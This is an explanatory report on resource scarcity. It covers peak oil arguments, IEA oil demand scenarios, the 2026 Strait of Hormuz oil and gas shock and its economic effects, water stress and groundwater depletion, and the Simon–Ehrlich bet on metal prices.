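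Oil production can grow while the energy left for society shrinks, if the energy return (the energy produced per unit of energy spent producing it) falls far enough. For example, if output rises from 100 to 105 units while the return drops from 20 to 8, the energy left for society falls from 95 units to about 92. The concern is reasonable because shale oil and tar sands generally take more energy to produce than the giant Middle Eastern fields did.

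Two things weaken this argument. A return of 10 still leaves nine-tenths of the energy, so the loss is small until the return gets very low. Oil producers also don't have to use oil to produce oil. Canadian companies heat tar sands with natural gas, which is worth less to them than the liquid fuel they obtain. This can make sense even at a poor return, while gas is cheap. But it makes the oil supply depend on other fuels and adds to the emissions from each barrel.

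#### The energy trap

Murphy's "energy trap" is about timing. New infrastructure needs energy to build it, and after the peak that energy is already short.

Suppose a country uses 100 units of energy a year and its supply falls by 2 units every year. It can build solar farms, but each one takes four years to produce the energy used to build it, so replacing 2 units of yearly supply takes 8 units up front. If the country builds enough every year to halt the decline, its people have 90 units a year to use from the first year. If it builds nothing, they have 98 units in the first year and 96 in the second, and they aren't worse off than under the building programme until the sixth year. A government that faces an election in the fourth year will be tempted to wait, but waiting will leave a larger gap to fill.

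The size of the trap depends on the payback time. Modern solar panels return the energy used to make them in about a year in most places. With a payback of one year, the same building programme uses 2 units of energy a year instead of 8. People live on 96 units, and by the third year they are better off than if the country had waited. Much of the energy used to make panels also comes from coal and electricity rather than oil. Do the Math concedes that a shortage of liquid fuel doesn't directly mean a shortage of electricity, but compares the situation to kidney failure, which leaves the hands and legs intact but still stops the patient from gardening. Delivering panels takes lorries and ships, and grids, batteries and vehicles add to the energy needed. The trap is therefore much shallower than it looked in 2012, though a country that starts late and has to rebuild everything at once could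 still fall into it.

#### Oil limits as financial trouble

Gail Tverberg, an actuary who writes about resource limits, argued in a 2015 blog post that oil limits would appear first as financial problems, with low oil prices rather than the high ones people expect (*Putting the Real Story of Energy and the Economy Together*, Our Finite World).

Her argument starts with diminishing returns. Each barrel takes more labour and capital than the last, so the economy gets fewer useful goods for the same effort and ordinary workers' wages buy less. For a time, borrowing hides this by letting people buy houses and cars they couldn't otherwise afford. When they can't borrow more, they buy less, and the prices of oil and other commodities fall below what producers need. Oil companies then cut investment and default. If enough of them do, banks fail and businesses can't pay their workers. Oil output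 falls because the financial system has broken down, even though plenty of oil is still underground.

From the bank failures onwards, this is the same sequence that turned the slump of 1929 into the Great Depression. Tverberg adds a physical cause for the start of the sequence. The oil price had halved in the second half of 2014, which she linked to slower growth of debt in China and the end of large-scale bond purchases by the US central bank. Most analysts blamed the flood of shale oil and OPEC's decision in November 2014 not to cut its own output. If buyers were running out of money, the price should have stayed low and output should have fallen for good, whereas both should have recovered after a temporary glut.

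Our Finite World had predicted that oil output would soon drop, that prices could not really recover, and that shale drillers would probably be unable to borrow enough to grow again. But world output was higher in 2018 than in 2015, and American shale output reached new records. The oil price averaged more than $70 in 2018 and about $100 in 2022. The early steps of the sequence it predicted did take place, as more than 200 North American oil and gas producers went bankrupt between 2015 and 2019. However, creditors absorbed the losses, other companies took over the wells, and no banking crisis followed.

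The 2008 crisis is better evidence for the link between oil and finance. The economist James Hamilton calculated that without the preceding surge in oil prices, the American economy might not have counted as in recession from late 2007 to the autumn of 2008. Expensive petrol left households with less to spend just as many were struggling with their mortgages. Bad mortgages caused most of the crisis, but an oil shock can push a fragile financial system towards one. That is a much weaker claim than saying that oil limits make a financial collapse inevitable.

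#### Murphy's wager

These mistaken dates do not refute Murphy's last argument, which requires only a modest chance of scarcity. He argues that a world that prepares for scarcity unnecessarily loses some growth and can use the energy later, while one that wrongly counts on plenty may face collapse. He compares preparation to fire insurance, and says that he could dismiss the danger only if he put its chance below 1%. He also admits that he might be making the same mistake as Thomas Malthus, the English economist who warned in 1798 that population would outgrow food and did not foresee fossil fuels.

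The wager is a good reason to hold oil stocks and develop substitutes early, which is worth doing for other reasons as well. It is a weaker reason to give up growth, because restraint is a large sacrifice for people who have too little energy now. The wager also cannot show that peak oil is the nearest danger, because anyone who gives an AI takeover, a pandemic or a nuclear war more than a 1% chance could make the same case for each.

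### From peak supply to peak demand

Since about 2015, the debate has largely shifted from supply to demand. Most analysts who expect a peak now think the world will start to want less oil, however much is left in the ground. Output would fall after either kind of peak, but the price can help show which one has arrived. If geology limits supply, buyers bid the price up, whereas if demand falls, producers compete for the remaining customers and the price tends to fall.

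Nobody knows when demand will peak, so the IEA calculates what would follow from different sets of policies instead of offering a single forecast. According to The Times of Israel's *Iran war sparked ‘largest threat’ to energy security in history* (2026), the IEA's November 2026 outlook has a cautious scenario based on policies already in place, a middle one that adds measures governments have announced but not adopted, and one in which the world reaches net zero emissions by 2050.

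In the IEA's middle scenario, "stated policies", demand levels off at around 103 million barrels a day by 2030 and then slowly declines, as Shafaq News' *IEA* (2026) reports. By 2035 it is just over 101 million, slightly below the 102 million of 2025.

In the current-policies scenario, oil demand keeps growing. Mint's *India to drive global oil demand growth* (2026) gives 106 million barrels a day for 2035. It doesn't name the scenario, but the figure is about 5 million above the one for stated policies and close to the 105 million that the IEA projected under current policies a year earlier. That earlier projection reached 113 million in 2050, according to Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025). Electric cars reduce petrol use in this scenario too, but petrochemicals, aviation and heavy lorries together add 5 million barrels a day by 2035, more than offsetting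 the reduction, according to the Institute for Energy Research's *IEA Refocuses on Energy Security After Years of Climate Change Nonsense* (2026). Both scenarios assume that ships can pass freely through the Strait of Hormuz by the end of 2027.

The choice of scenario is political as well as technical. The IEA dropped the current-policies scenario in 2020 after campaigners complained that it understated the growth of renewable energy, and a US House committee later pressed for its return, according to The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years without global change* (2025). Fatih Birol, the agency's head, said it attached no probabilities to any of its scenarios.

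Most of the dispute is about cars. In the 2025 current policies scenario, electric cars reach 90% of sales in China and the European Union by 2035 but stay at around 15% in countries such as the United States and India. Bousso doubts that American drivers would keep buying an outdated technology while a better one gets cheaper. He also points out that growing use of petrol would require new refineries, which investors would build only if oil stayed expensive, and expensive oil would lead more people to buy electric cars. *Five Lessons From the IEA’s 2025 World Energy Outlook*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a think tank, makes the related objection that freezing policy and letting clean technology stall is not "business as usual".

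These objections make the current-policies path look too high, but the stated-policies path may be too low, because governments often fail to carry out what they announce. The expected date of the peak has also been moving later. In the IEA's 2024 outlook, demand peaked before 2030 in every scenario. A year later the agency raised its stated-policies estimate for 2035 by 1.3 million barrels a day, S&P Global reported. OPEC, whose members depend on oil sales, sees no peak. It expected demand of 123 million barrels a day by mid-century, and in June 2026 it raised its 2050 forecast, according to Argus Media's *Opec revises 2050 oil demand forecast higher* (2026). Forecasts of peak demand could prove wrong repeatedly, as forecasts of peak supply did.

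A supply interruption can bring the peak in demand closer. The IEA's 2026 outlook includes a case in which the Gulf crisis continues and governments speed up electrification in response. Oil demand then falls to 97 million barrels a day in 2035 and 85 million in 2050, with electric vehicles alone displacing more than 11 million barrels a day by 2035. This case illustrates the economists' answer to peak oil, although the high prices that drive the shift are painful while they last.

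The world would not run short of oil in the ground before 2050 on any of these paths. Even if demand climbed to 113 million barrels a day, the world would use a little under 1,000 billion barrels between 2026 and 2050, compared with reported reserves of 1,700 billion. Geology would limit supply by then only if those reserves were badly overstated.

Too little investment could still limit oil supply. The IEA estimated in 2025 that output from existing oil fields would fall by about 8% a year if companies stopped spending on them, which would halve it in a little over eight years. Under governments' stated policies, demand would fall by less than half a per cent a year in the early 2030s. Oil companies therefore have to keep replacing most of what their fields lose, even after demand has peaked. If they expect a steep fall in demand and invest too little, supply could fall much faster than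 demand. Shale drillers can respond to the resulting price rise within months, but a large offshore field may take a decade to develop, so the shortage could last for years even with plenty of oil still underground.

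## Sudden energy shortage and the 2026 oil and gas shock

Energy can run short within weeks even when plenty is left in the ground, because much of it travels along a few shipping routes. The largest interruption of this kind on record began in February 2026, when war closed most of the Strait of Hormuz, the passage between Iran and Oman that ships use to leave the Persian Gulf.

### How a closed route leads to hardship

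Stored oil is more useful in an interruption than in depletion, because it only has to last until the ships return. But an interruption discourages investment in substitutes, because a company that builds a synthetic-fuel plant while oil costs $140 a barrel may go bankrupt when the route reopens and the price drops to $70.

Closing a route hurts hardly anyone abroad at first, because ships that left before the closure keep arriving. A tanker takes about three weeks to sail from the Gulf to Japan. After that, refineries draw on stocks. Suppose a country imports all of the 1 million barrels of oil it uses each day and has 90 days' worth in storage, the minimum the IEA requires of its 32 members. If it loses 40% of its imports and its people cut their use by a tenth, it has to take 300,000 barrels a day out of storage, and the stored oil lasts 300 days. With 20 days' worth in storage, it would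 run out in under ten weeks. Many poorer countries don't belong to the IEA and hold far less than 90 days' worth.

Exporters are meanwhile looking for routes that avoid the Strait of Hormuz. Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day went through the strait. Pipelines that bypass it had only 3.5–5.5 million barrels a day of spare capacity, all in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to the IEA's *The Middle East and Global Energy Markets*. Qatar has no other route for its liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid for shipping.

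Higher prices close whatever gap remains. Most estimates imply that a 10% rise in the oil price reduces use by only 1–2% at first, partly because drivers can't replace their cars in a month, so cutting use by 5% takes a price rise of 25–50%. Rich importers can pay it and poor ones often can't, so the physical shortage ends up in the poor countries. Governments there may limit how much petrol each driver can buy, or cut off electricity to districts in turn. Factories without fuel or raw materials stop, and their workers lose wages.

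An oil and gas shock can also cause hunger, because farmers need diesel for tractors and pumps, and manufacturers make nitrogen fertiliser from gas. More than 30% of world trade in urea, a common nitrogen fertiliser, passes through the Strait of Hormuz, along with about 20% of the trade in ammonia and phosphate. A farmer who can't afford urea at planting time harvests less several months later, so food may become scarcer after oil starts flowing again.

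### From the February strikes to early December

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran responded by shutting the Strait of Hormuz, according to Investment Executive's *IMF expects world economy to grow a sluggish 3% this year* (2026). On 2 March an attack stopped production at Ras Laffan in Qatar, the world's largest plant for liquefying gas. On 11 March the IEA's members agreed to release a record 400 million barrels of emergency oil. An average of only 2.7 million barrels a day got through the strait from March to May, according to the IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026). In early April a benchmark price for North Sea crude reached a record $144 a barrel, more than double its pre-war level.

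The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire in mid-June, and exports picked up, but the agreement soon broke down. Gulf producers pumped 8.3 million barrels a day less in July than before the war, according to Xinhua's *IEA cuts 2026 oil demand forecast amid Hormuz disruption* (2026). In August, 7.6 million barrels a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz, 13.1 million below the pre-war level, Shafaq News reports.

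The main detour was a Saudi pipeline carrying crude to the Red Sea, but by late September the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen allied with Iran, had attacked and threatened ships linked to Saudi Arabia. Gnana (2026) reports in *Oil flows through Strait of Hormuz rise on Saudi pivot* that traffic through the region's three main oil chokepoints was 61% below pre-war levels.

Supply then recovered faster than the IEA had expected, partly because more tankers crossed Hormuz with their tracking signals off. Gulf oil exports reached 18.4 million barrels a day in October, still 26% below the pre-war level (The Tribune, *Global oil market to return to surplus in Q4 2026*, 2026). On 13 November the IEA forecast that world supply would exceed demand by 1.7 million barrels a day in the fourth quarter (Business Standard, *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover*, 2026). World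 output in October was still 2.9 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier, but high prices and disrupted deliveries had also reduced consumption.

In its annual outlook, published on 19 November, the IEA estimated the cumulative loss of supplies from the Gulf at 2.8 billion barrels of oil and 60 billion cubic metres of gas. That much oil would meet the world's needs for about 27 days.

The recovery has since partly reversed. Gulf crude exports fell to about 13 million barrels a day in November, according to *Hormuz workarounds keep Mideast oil flowing, but risks mount*, an early-December Associated Press report in Daily Sabah. About two-thirds of this oil leaves through a shipping lane near Oman that American forces protect. Attacks hit at least 33 ships during the month, and 26 seafarers have died at work since the war began. The export figure comes from the consultancy Rystad Energy,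 which puts pre-war crude exports at 15–16 million barrels a day. By its count, exports had almost fully recovered in October. The IEA also counted 15 million barrels a day that month, but put this at only 82% of the pre-war level.

### Where the missing oil came from

Zawya (2026) reports that Gulf producers were holding back more than 14 million barrels of oil a day in May, over an eighth of what the world normally uses. IEA figures published in June show roughly how the world managed without that oil.

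| How the world covered the loss, spring 2026 | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| Surplus that the IEA had forecast for 2026 before the war | 3.7 |
| Withdrawals from stocks | 3.8 |
| Oil use below the pre-war forecast | about 5.8 |
| Total | about 13.3 |

Producers elsewhere probably supplied much of the rest, since the United States, Kazakhstan, Brazil and Venezuela all raised their output. The figures also cover slightly different periods, so they can't match exactly.

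The surplus was lucky, because if the war had started in a year when supply only just met demand, the world would have had to draw down its stocks about twice as fast or use much less oil. China also helped by buying less. It had spent months storing more oil than it needed, and between February and May it cut its crude imports by 40%, or 4.6 million barrels a day, which left more for other countries.

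The fall in use contributed the most and did the most harm. Some of it was fairly painless, such as people driving less or switching to electric cars. But plastics and chemical plants had to cut production because they couldn't get raw materials, and some families could no longer afford cooking gas.

### Comparison with the 1970s

IEA head Fatih Birol said in April that the world was losing about 13 million barrels a day, compared with 5 million in each of the 1973 and 1979 crises (Fortune, 2026). A month earlier, he had called the shock "the combination of two oil crises and one gas crisis" (The Nation, *IEA warns Iran conflict could trigger an energy crisis*, 2026).

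He was right about the oil by volume, although the world economy is now about four times as large as in 1973, so a daily loss 2.6 times as large is smaller relative to the economy. But the 2026 shock has lasted longer. The Arab embargo ended after five months, and at 5 million barrels a day it would have removed about 750 million barrels. The 2.8 billion barrels lost by November are nearly four times as many, so the two total losses are roughly equal relative to the size of the economy.

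The gas crisis turned out milder than Birol feared. In March he estimated the loss at about 140 billion cubic metres, which must have included future losses, and compared it with the 75 billion lost after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The actual loss by November was 60 billion. Other exporters had replaced about three-quarters of the missing LNG by July, according to the IEA.

The world economy has coped much better in 2026 than it did after the 1973 oil embargo. Growth fell from more than 6% in 1973 to an average of little more than 1% over the next two years, although oil was only part of the cause and inflation had been rising before the embargo. The oil price nearly quadrupled within a few months of the embargo and stayed high. In 2026 it roughly doubled at its peaks in April and October, but by mid-November it was about $93 a barrel, some 30% above the pre-war level. Importers in 1973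 also lacked the shared emergency stocks that the IEA has organised since 1974.

The IEA's members have released emergency oil together six times: in 1991, 2005 and 2011, twice in 2022, and in 2026. Counting 2022 once, there were five serious interruptions in 52 years, or roughly a 10% chance in any given year. A given country suffers an economic disaster about a third as often, but most of the oil interruptions were far milder. Hurricane Katrina prompted the 2005 release and the Libyan civil war prompted the 2011 release, and few people outside the oil trade remember either as an energy crisis.

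### Why the world economy kept growing

The IMF (2026) estimated in April that the world economy would have grown by 3.4% in 2026 without the war. It forecast 3.1% growth if the disruption was limited, and 2.5% or about 2% in two scenarios where it lasted longer. The disruption did last, but the IMF's October forecast was still 3.1%. By this measure, the loss was only about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 in the milder scenario, although neither scenario exactly matches what happened.

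The stocks and detours explain part of the difference. Before its October meetings, the IMF also credited countries' switch to other energy sources, their efforts to curb demand, and heavy investment in AI, according to the Irish Examiner's *IMF* (2026). AI investment makes the war's effect on growth look smaller than it was, because a technology boom would have raised growth in peacetime too. If the boom has been stronger than the IMF expected in April, growth without the war would have been above 3.4%, and the war has reduced it by more than 0.3 points. The boom also did little for countries that import fuel and make no chips. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) describes this split, with AI raising growth in countries in the technology supply chain and the war weighing on energy importers.

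Much of what importers lost also became income for others. The world will spend $1.6 trillion on imported oil and gas in 2026, 25% more than in 2025. The extra $320 billion or so is nearly 0.3% of world output, but part of it went to recipients such as American oil companies and tanker owners, who can spend it. World output therefore falls by less than importers' bills rise, though countries that only pay receive none of this income.

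### The buffers that are running out

By November the IEA's members had put about 330 million of the 400 million emergency barrels on the market, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Erstmals wird weltweit mehr gekühlt als geheizt* (2026). Another 71 million will follow by the end of February. If exports fell back to their level in May, those 71 million barrels would replace five days of lost supply. The members pledged only part of their reserves, so they could agree to release more, but each release leaves less for the next emergency.

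Cui (2026) reports in *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩* that total oil stocks have fallen by 462 million barrels since the war began. That is less than 6% of the 8.2 billion barrels stored beforehand, but much of the stored oil was never available because pipelines and tanks need a minimum amount to work. Stocks rose again in October, but only at sea. Stocks on land kept falling and are at their lowest since at least 2016.

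Diesel is scarcer than crude, and extra crude doesn't help until a refinery processes it. The war shut nearly 3 million barrels a day of refining capacity in the Gulf, and Ukrainian attacks have reduced Russia's output. In mid-November European diesel cost close to $180 a barrel, about 77% above its pre-war price. Lorries, tractors and many generators run on diesel, so a diesel shortage can raise food prices even when there is a surplus of crude.

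The detours are expensive too. Hiring a tanker normally costs $30,000–50,000 a day but now costs hundreds of thousands, and shipping a barrel to Asia has cost as much as $37. According to Gulf Industry, IMF head Kristalina Georgieva warned that "the energy shock is not over", citing approaching winter and the need to refill reserves.

### Who was hurt most

More than 4 billion people live in countries that depend on the Strait of Hormuz for over 30% of their oil. Asia took about 80% of the oil and almost 90% of the LNG that passed through the strait before the war. But a country's dependence on the strait poorly predicts how much a disruption will hurt it. Japan gets nearly all its crude from the Middle East, but it has large reserves and can outbid most other buyers. Poorer importers in Asia and Africa have neither advantage. In the IMF's April scenarios, a long disruption hurt emerging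 economies almost twice as much as rich ones. The IMF's later article *Global Economy Endures War Shock* describes the damage in Africa as "more conspicuous" than elsewhere.

Within these countries, families who already struggled to pay for energy face the greatest immediate risk, according to Anews' *Hormuz supply shock reshaping how countries meet their energy needs* (2026). Many cook with bottled gas, which comes partly from the Gulf. If they can't afford it, they may go back to wood or charcoal and breathe the smoke. This hardly shows up in average growth figures, because poor families spend so little.

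Output has fallen most in the exporting countries, above all Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar, because they can't sell much of their oil and gas and the fighting has damaged their plants. Iran has lost most of its income from oil. It had 136 million barrels afloat or in storage abroad when the war began, but an American naval blockade stopped it from replacing what it sold. Payments from China arrive late, and after the last one, perhaps in mid-December, Iran's oil revenue will fall to zero.

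An energy shortage has therefore already arrived, and for a few countries it is an economic disaster. But the world has not entered a recession, and nothing so far suggests deaths on the scale of a global catastrophe. The shortage of fertiliser may take longer to affect harvests.

### What a longer closure could change

A second closure as complete as the one in spring would hurt more than the first. During the first, the pre-war surplus and stocks together covered about 7.5 million barrels a day. Without them, people would have had to cut their oil use by more than twice as much as they did. The IEA forecasts a surplus of about 3.8 million barrels a day for 2027, but it would help little because it is largely oil that the Gulf has yet to export.

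Damage to energy plants would disrupt supply for longer than a blocked shipping route, because ships can return within weeks but a gas plant may take years to repair. By March the fighting had badly damaged at least 40 energy sites, and the IEA expects the world to lose about 140 billion cubic metres of LNG between 2026 and 2030 through damage and delays. Iran has so far mostly attacked ships, which puts pressure on its opponents with less risk of a wider war. Hamidreza Azizi, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, thinks Iran may escalate before its position gets any weaker. Israel has asked for American permission to strike Iran again, but the Trump administration has so far refused.

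A long closure would also make the strait less important. If shipping stays risky for years, new pipelines, other suppliers and lower demand could reduce the oil that must pass through it to 8.5 million barrels a day in 2030 and under 2 million by 2035, Anews reports. In the IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans*, Birol compares the likely change in investment to the one after the 1970s shocks. Since February, 25 countries have announced new policies to replace other fuels with electricity. Solar and nuclear power stand to gain most, although some Asian countries may burn coal for longer.

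The pipelines being built or considered could carry another 7 million barrels a day and would cost about $40 billion. That is an eighth of what importers are paying extra for oil and gas in 2026 alone, so building them earlier would have been cheap protection, even though an enemy can attack pipelines too. Gulf states expect to spend the next four or five years building new ones. Until then, another closure would leave importers dependent on stocks they have already run down.

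## Water shortage and the depletion of metals and minerals

Water shortages stay regional because hardly anyone ships water in bulk, whereas the oil shortage of 2026 spread around the world. One region can run dry while another a few hundred kilometres away has floods. Metals are more like oil because they trade on world markets, so buyers everywhere pay more when a large mine closes or a government stops exports.

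### Why water differs from oil

Oil is gone once it is burned, but rain and snow refill rivers every year. A country can use that yearly supply of water forever, so it runs short only if people take more than arrives or if less arrives than they planned for.

Water is also far too bulky and cheap to ship like oil. People take about 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year from rivers, lakes and the ground, or nearly 500 tonnes per person, compared with about 0.6 tonnes of oil. A tonne of crude cost nearly $700 in mid-November, so it is worth shipping halfway around the world. Desalination plants can make a tonne of fresh water for about a dollar or less, and shipping it a long way by tanker would cost many times that. Canals can carry water a long way downhill, but they can't carry it across an ocean from Canada's lakes to Yemen.

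Prices give little warning of a groundwater shortage. Most farmers who irrigate from wells pay for the pump and the electricity but not for the water, and several Indian states supply the electricity almost free. A farmer also gains little by pumping less, because neighbours draw on the same aquifer (a layer of rock or sand that holds groundwater) and can take whatever the farmer leaves. Pumping gets more expensive only as the water level drops, and by then much of the water has gone. The owner of an oil field, by contrast, can leave oil in the ground and sell it later if the price is likely to rise.

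### Water stress and overdraft

Water stress is the ratio of the water people withdraw to the renewable supply. The World Resources Institute (WRI), a research organisation in Washington, calls it "extremely high" when it exceeds 80%, according to Down To Earth's *Quarter of global population faces extremely high water stress each year*.

Suppose a river basin has a renewable supply of 1,000 million cubic metres a year and people withdraw 850 million. Water stress is 85%, but in a normal year there is enough for everyone. If a drought cuts the supply by a fifth, to 800 million, the same withdrawals are 106% of supply. The missing 50 million has to come from reservoirs or groundwater.

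Groundwater overdraft means pumping out more than rain and rivers put back. If an aquifer gains 100 million cubic metres a year and farmers pump 150 million, the overdraft is 50 million. With 2,000 million in usable storage, the aquifer would last forty years. Farmers could end the overdraft at any time by pumping a third less, but the longer they wait, the less water they will have left for droughts. Some of the damage is permanent, because emptied layers of clay can compact and never hold as much water again. *Global Water Bankruptcy* (Madani, 2026), written for the United Nations University, reports that nearly 700 sinkholes had opened by late 2025 in Türkiye's Konya Plain, where farmers pump groundwater for maize and sugar beet.

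A high ratio doesn't always mean hardship. Belgium is among the 25 countries that WRI puts in its worst category, but few Belgians lack drinking water. Some of the withdrawn water flows back into rivers, where others can use it again, and a rich country can afford to clean it. Many people who live next to a full river have no safe drinking water because nobody has built the pipes. Missing pipes explain much of the UN's figure of 2.2 billion people without safely managed drinking water, which is often quoted as a measure of scarcity.

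### How much of the world is short of water

The world as a whole has plenty of water, but some places run short in some months. In 2021, people withdrew about 19% of the renewable fresh water available after setting aside what rivers need to stay healthy, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. About four billion people, half of humanity, face severe scarcity for at least one month a year.

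In the World Resources Institute's (WRI) 2023 data, a quarter of the world's population lived in the 25 countries under extremely high water stress, most of them in the Middle East and North Africa. WRI's *17 countries home to one quarter of the world's population* (2019) listed only 17 countries but gave the same share of the population, so the longer list doesn't show that many more people are affected. Pakistan dropped off the list between the two editions, more likely because WRI revised its data than because Pakistan had more water. The long-term trend is clearer, as demand has more than doubled since 1960 and WRI expects it to grow by another 20–25% by 2050, according to Zawya's *Global water demand projected to increase by 20-25% by 2050*.

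In January 2026 the United Nations University declared that the world had entered an era of "global water bankruptcy". A region is water bankrupt when people have long withdrawn more than the renewable supply and safe limits allow, and the damage is irreversible or too expensive to repair. It can therefore be bankrupt even in a year of floods. United Nations University's *World Enters “Era of Global Water Bankruptcy”* (2026) distinguishes bankruptcy from water stress, which can still be reversed, and from a water crisis, which is a shock that people can get through.

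The evidence for groundwater overdraft is strong. About 70% of major aquifers show a long-term decline, and groundwater supplies more than 40% of irrigation and half of household use. Three billion people and over half of food production are in areas where total water storage is "declining or unstable". This is a looser measure because unstable storage may recover, so it does not mean that half of the world's food will soon be lost. Calling the bankruptcy "global" is a judgement. Madani accepts that many basins are not bankrupt, but argues that enough have failed for trade and migration to spread the effects to the rest.

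Droughts cost about $307 billion a year, according to the same report, close to the extra $320 billion that importers are paying for oil and gas in 2026. The fuel bill made headlines for months, while drought costs recur every year and fall largely on farmers.

### From dry wells to hunger and migration

Farmers are usually the first to suffer, because agriculture takes about 70% of the water that people withdraw and earns far less from each litre than a factory or a city does. Cities can adapt more easily. In 2018 Cape Town came close to "Day Zero", the day it would have shut off household taps. The city had cut its water use by more than half in three years by raising charges, setting strict limits and repairing leaking pipes, and then the rain returned.

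A farmer whose well fails can drill deeper, plant a crop that needs less water, or rely on rain and accept a smaller harvest. Each choice costs money, and those who can't afford any of them lose the farm's income. Some family members may look for work in a city. The poorest often stay because moving is expensive too, so the number of migrants can understate the hardship.

India, which pumps more groundwater than any other country, shows how large the loss might be. Meha Jain and colleagues estimated in 2021 that if farmers lost all access to groundwater in the areas where it is running out, winter crop area could shrink by a fifth nationally and by about two-thirds in those areas. If canals replaced the wells, the losses would be 7% nationally and 24% in those areas. Farming makes up about a sixth of India's economy. Even if farming lost a fifth of its output for the whole year, the direct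 loss would be about 3% of national output, well below the 10% threshold for an economic disaster. But hundreds of millions of people depend on farming for their living, and in the worst-hit districts the loss could easily exceed 10% of local output.

Lost harvests affect people elsewhere by raising food prices. In 2010 a drought cut Russia's wheat harvest by about a third, and the government banned exports. The world wheat price roughly doubled between June 2010 and early 2011, though Russia's drought was not the only cause. Families in rich countries barely noticed, but families that spent half their income on food had to eat less or give up something else.

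### Imported grain and desalinated water

Trade in food lets dry countries use other countries' rain. Geographers call this trade in "virtual water". Growing a tonne of wheat takes roughly 1,000 tonnes of water, so importing the wheat means shipping about a thousandth of the weight of the water. Egypt imports about 12 million tonnes of wheat in a typical year. Growing it at home would take around 12 cubic kilometres of water, more than a fifth of Egypt's share of the Nile.

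Saudi Arabia did the opposite and subsidised wheat grown in the desert with ancient groundwater. By the early 1990s it was one of the world's larger wheat exporters. The government later decided the water was worth more than the wheat, and stopped buying domestic wheat in 2016. Importing food works as long as a country has foreign currency and exporters are willing to sell, which Russia was not in 2010. Imports can also move the depletion elsewhere. Carole Dalin and colleagues estimated in 2017 that about 11% of the non-renewable groundwater used for irrigation went into crops for export, largely from Pakistan, the United States and India.

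Desalination can supply a coastal city almost without limit. Modern plants push seawater through a membrane and use 3–4 kilowatt-hours of electricity per cubic metre. Someone who uses 150 litres a day would need about 200 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly what an efficient refrigerator uses. But desalinated water is too expensive for most farming. At 50 cents a cubic metre, the water for a tonne of wheat would cost $500, while the wheat usually sells for $200–300. Worldwide, desalination plants produce only about 1% as much fresh water as people withdraw.

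Because desalination needs energy, an energy shortage can also cause a water shortage. Kuwait and Qatar get nearly all their drinking water from desalination, so an attack on a few coastal plants, or on the power stations that run them, could leave millions of people short of water within days. War is therefore a much nearer danger to these countries than depletion.

### Water and war

Countries have hardly ever fought a war over water, though politicians have predicted such wars for decades. Aaron Wolf, a geographer at Oregon State University, and his colleagues counted 1,831 dealings between countries over shared rivers from 1948 to 1999. About two-thirds were cooperative, and only 37 involved violence, 30 of them between Israel and its neighbours. Countries signed 157 water treaties in the same period. The clearest example of a water war is the one between two Mesopotamian cities, Lagash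 and Umma, about 4,500 years ago.

One likely reason is that war is a poor way to get water. A country would have to seize and hold the land upstream, which costs far more than importing grain or building a desalination plant. However, Wolf's data end in 1999, and many aquifers and rivers are in a worse state now. Treaties can also fail. The Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan survived several wars after 1960, but India suspended it in April 2025 after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir. India was using the river to put pressure on Pakistan in a conflict that had other causes.

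Violence within countries is more common. Madani charts a clear increase in water-related conflicts worldwide, based on the Water Conflict Chronology, a record kept by the Pacific Institute in California. The chronology includes fights over wells, but also the bombing of waterworks during wars about something else. More wars, or better reporting of them, would therefore raise the total even if nobody fought over water.

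The best-known case is Syria, where a severe drought from 2006 to 2010 preceded the civil war. Colin Kelley and colleagues argued in 2015 that climate change had made the drought more likely, and that as many as 1.5 million people had moved from farms to crowded cities, where the unrest then grew. Jan Selby and colleagues disputed this in 2017. They attributed the migration of only 40,000–60,000 families to the drought, found little evidence that the migrants had started the protests, and pointed out that the government had also cut subsidies for diesel and fertiliser. Neighbouring countries also had dry years but did not fall into civil war.

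In 2019, Katharine Mach and colleagues asked eleven experts how much the climate, including drought, had affected armed conflict within countries over the past century. The experts' estimates of the share of conflicts it had influenced ranged from 3% to 20%, and they thought poverty and weak government mattered more. Water shortage can make violence more likely in a badly governed country, but there is little evidence that it starts wars by itself.

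### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

Metals suited the most famous bet about scarcity because anyone can check their prices. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Nothing on that scale happened, and the food available per person has since grown by more than a third, according to Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026). The economist Julian Simon thought that scarcity would prompt people to find new supplies and substitutes, and he invited Ehrlich to choose any raw materials for a bet on their prices.

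In 1980 Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the two men bet $200 on each. Simon would pay the increase if inflation-adjusted prices rose over ten years, and Ehrlich would pay the decrease if they fell. All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07 in October 1990. By annual average prices, which don't exactly match the September prices used for the bet, tin and tungsten had fallen by more than 60%, but nickel and chromium had fallen only slightly. Nickel and chromium would have been more expensive than in 1980 if the bet had ended a year earlier, according to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025).

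Simon was partly right about why the prices fell. Drinks companies had replaced tin-plated cans with aluminium ones, and telephone companies had begun to replace copper cable with glass fibre. But he also benefited from good timing, because the bet started near the end of a decade of high commodity prices and a deep recession followed. In 1985 a cartel of governments that had propped up the price of tin ran out of money, and the price collapsed.

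Ehrlich would often have won if the bet had covered other dates. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski's *Luck or skill?* (2010) tested the same basket over all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich won 61.6% of them, with an average gain of 12.8%. He would have done best from 1998 to 2008, when China's growth drove up demand. Emmett and Grabowski's *Better lucky than good* (2022) likewise concludes that Ehrlich should have won more often than not if he had chosen his basket carefully.

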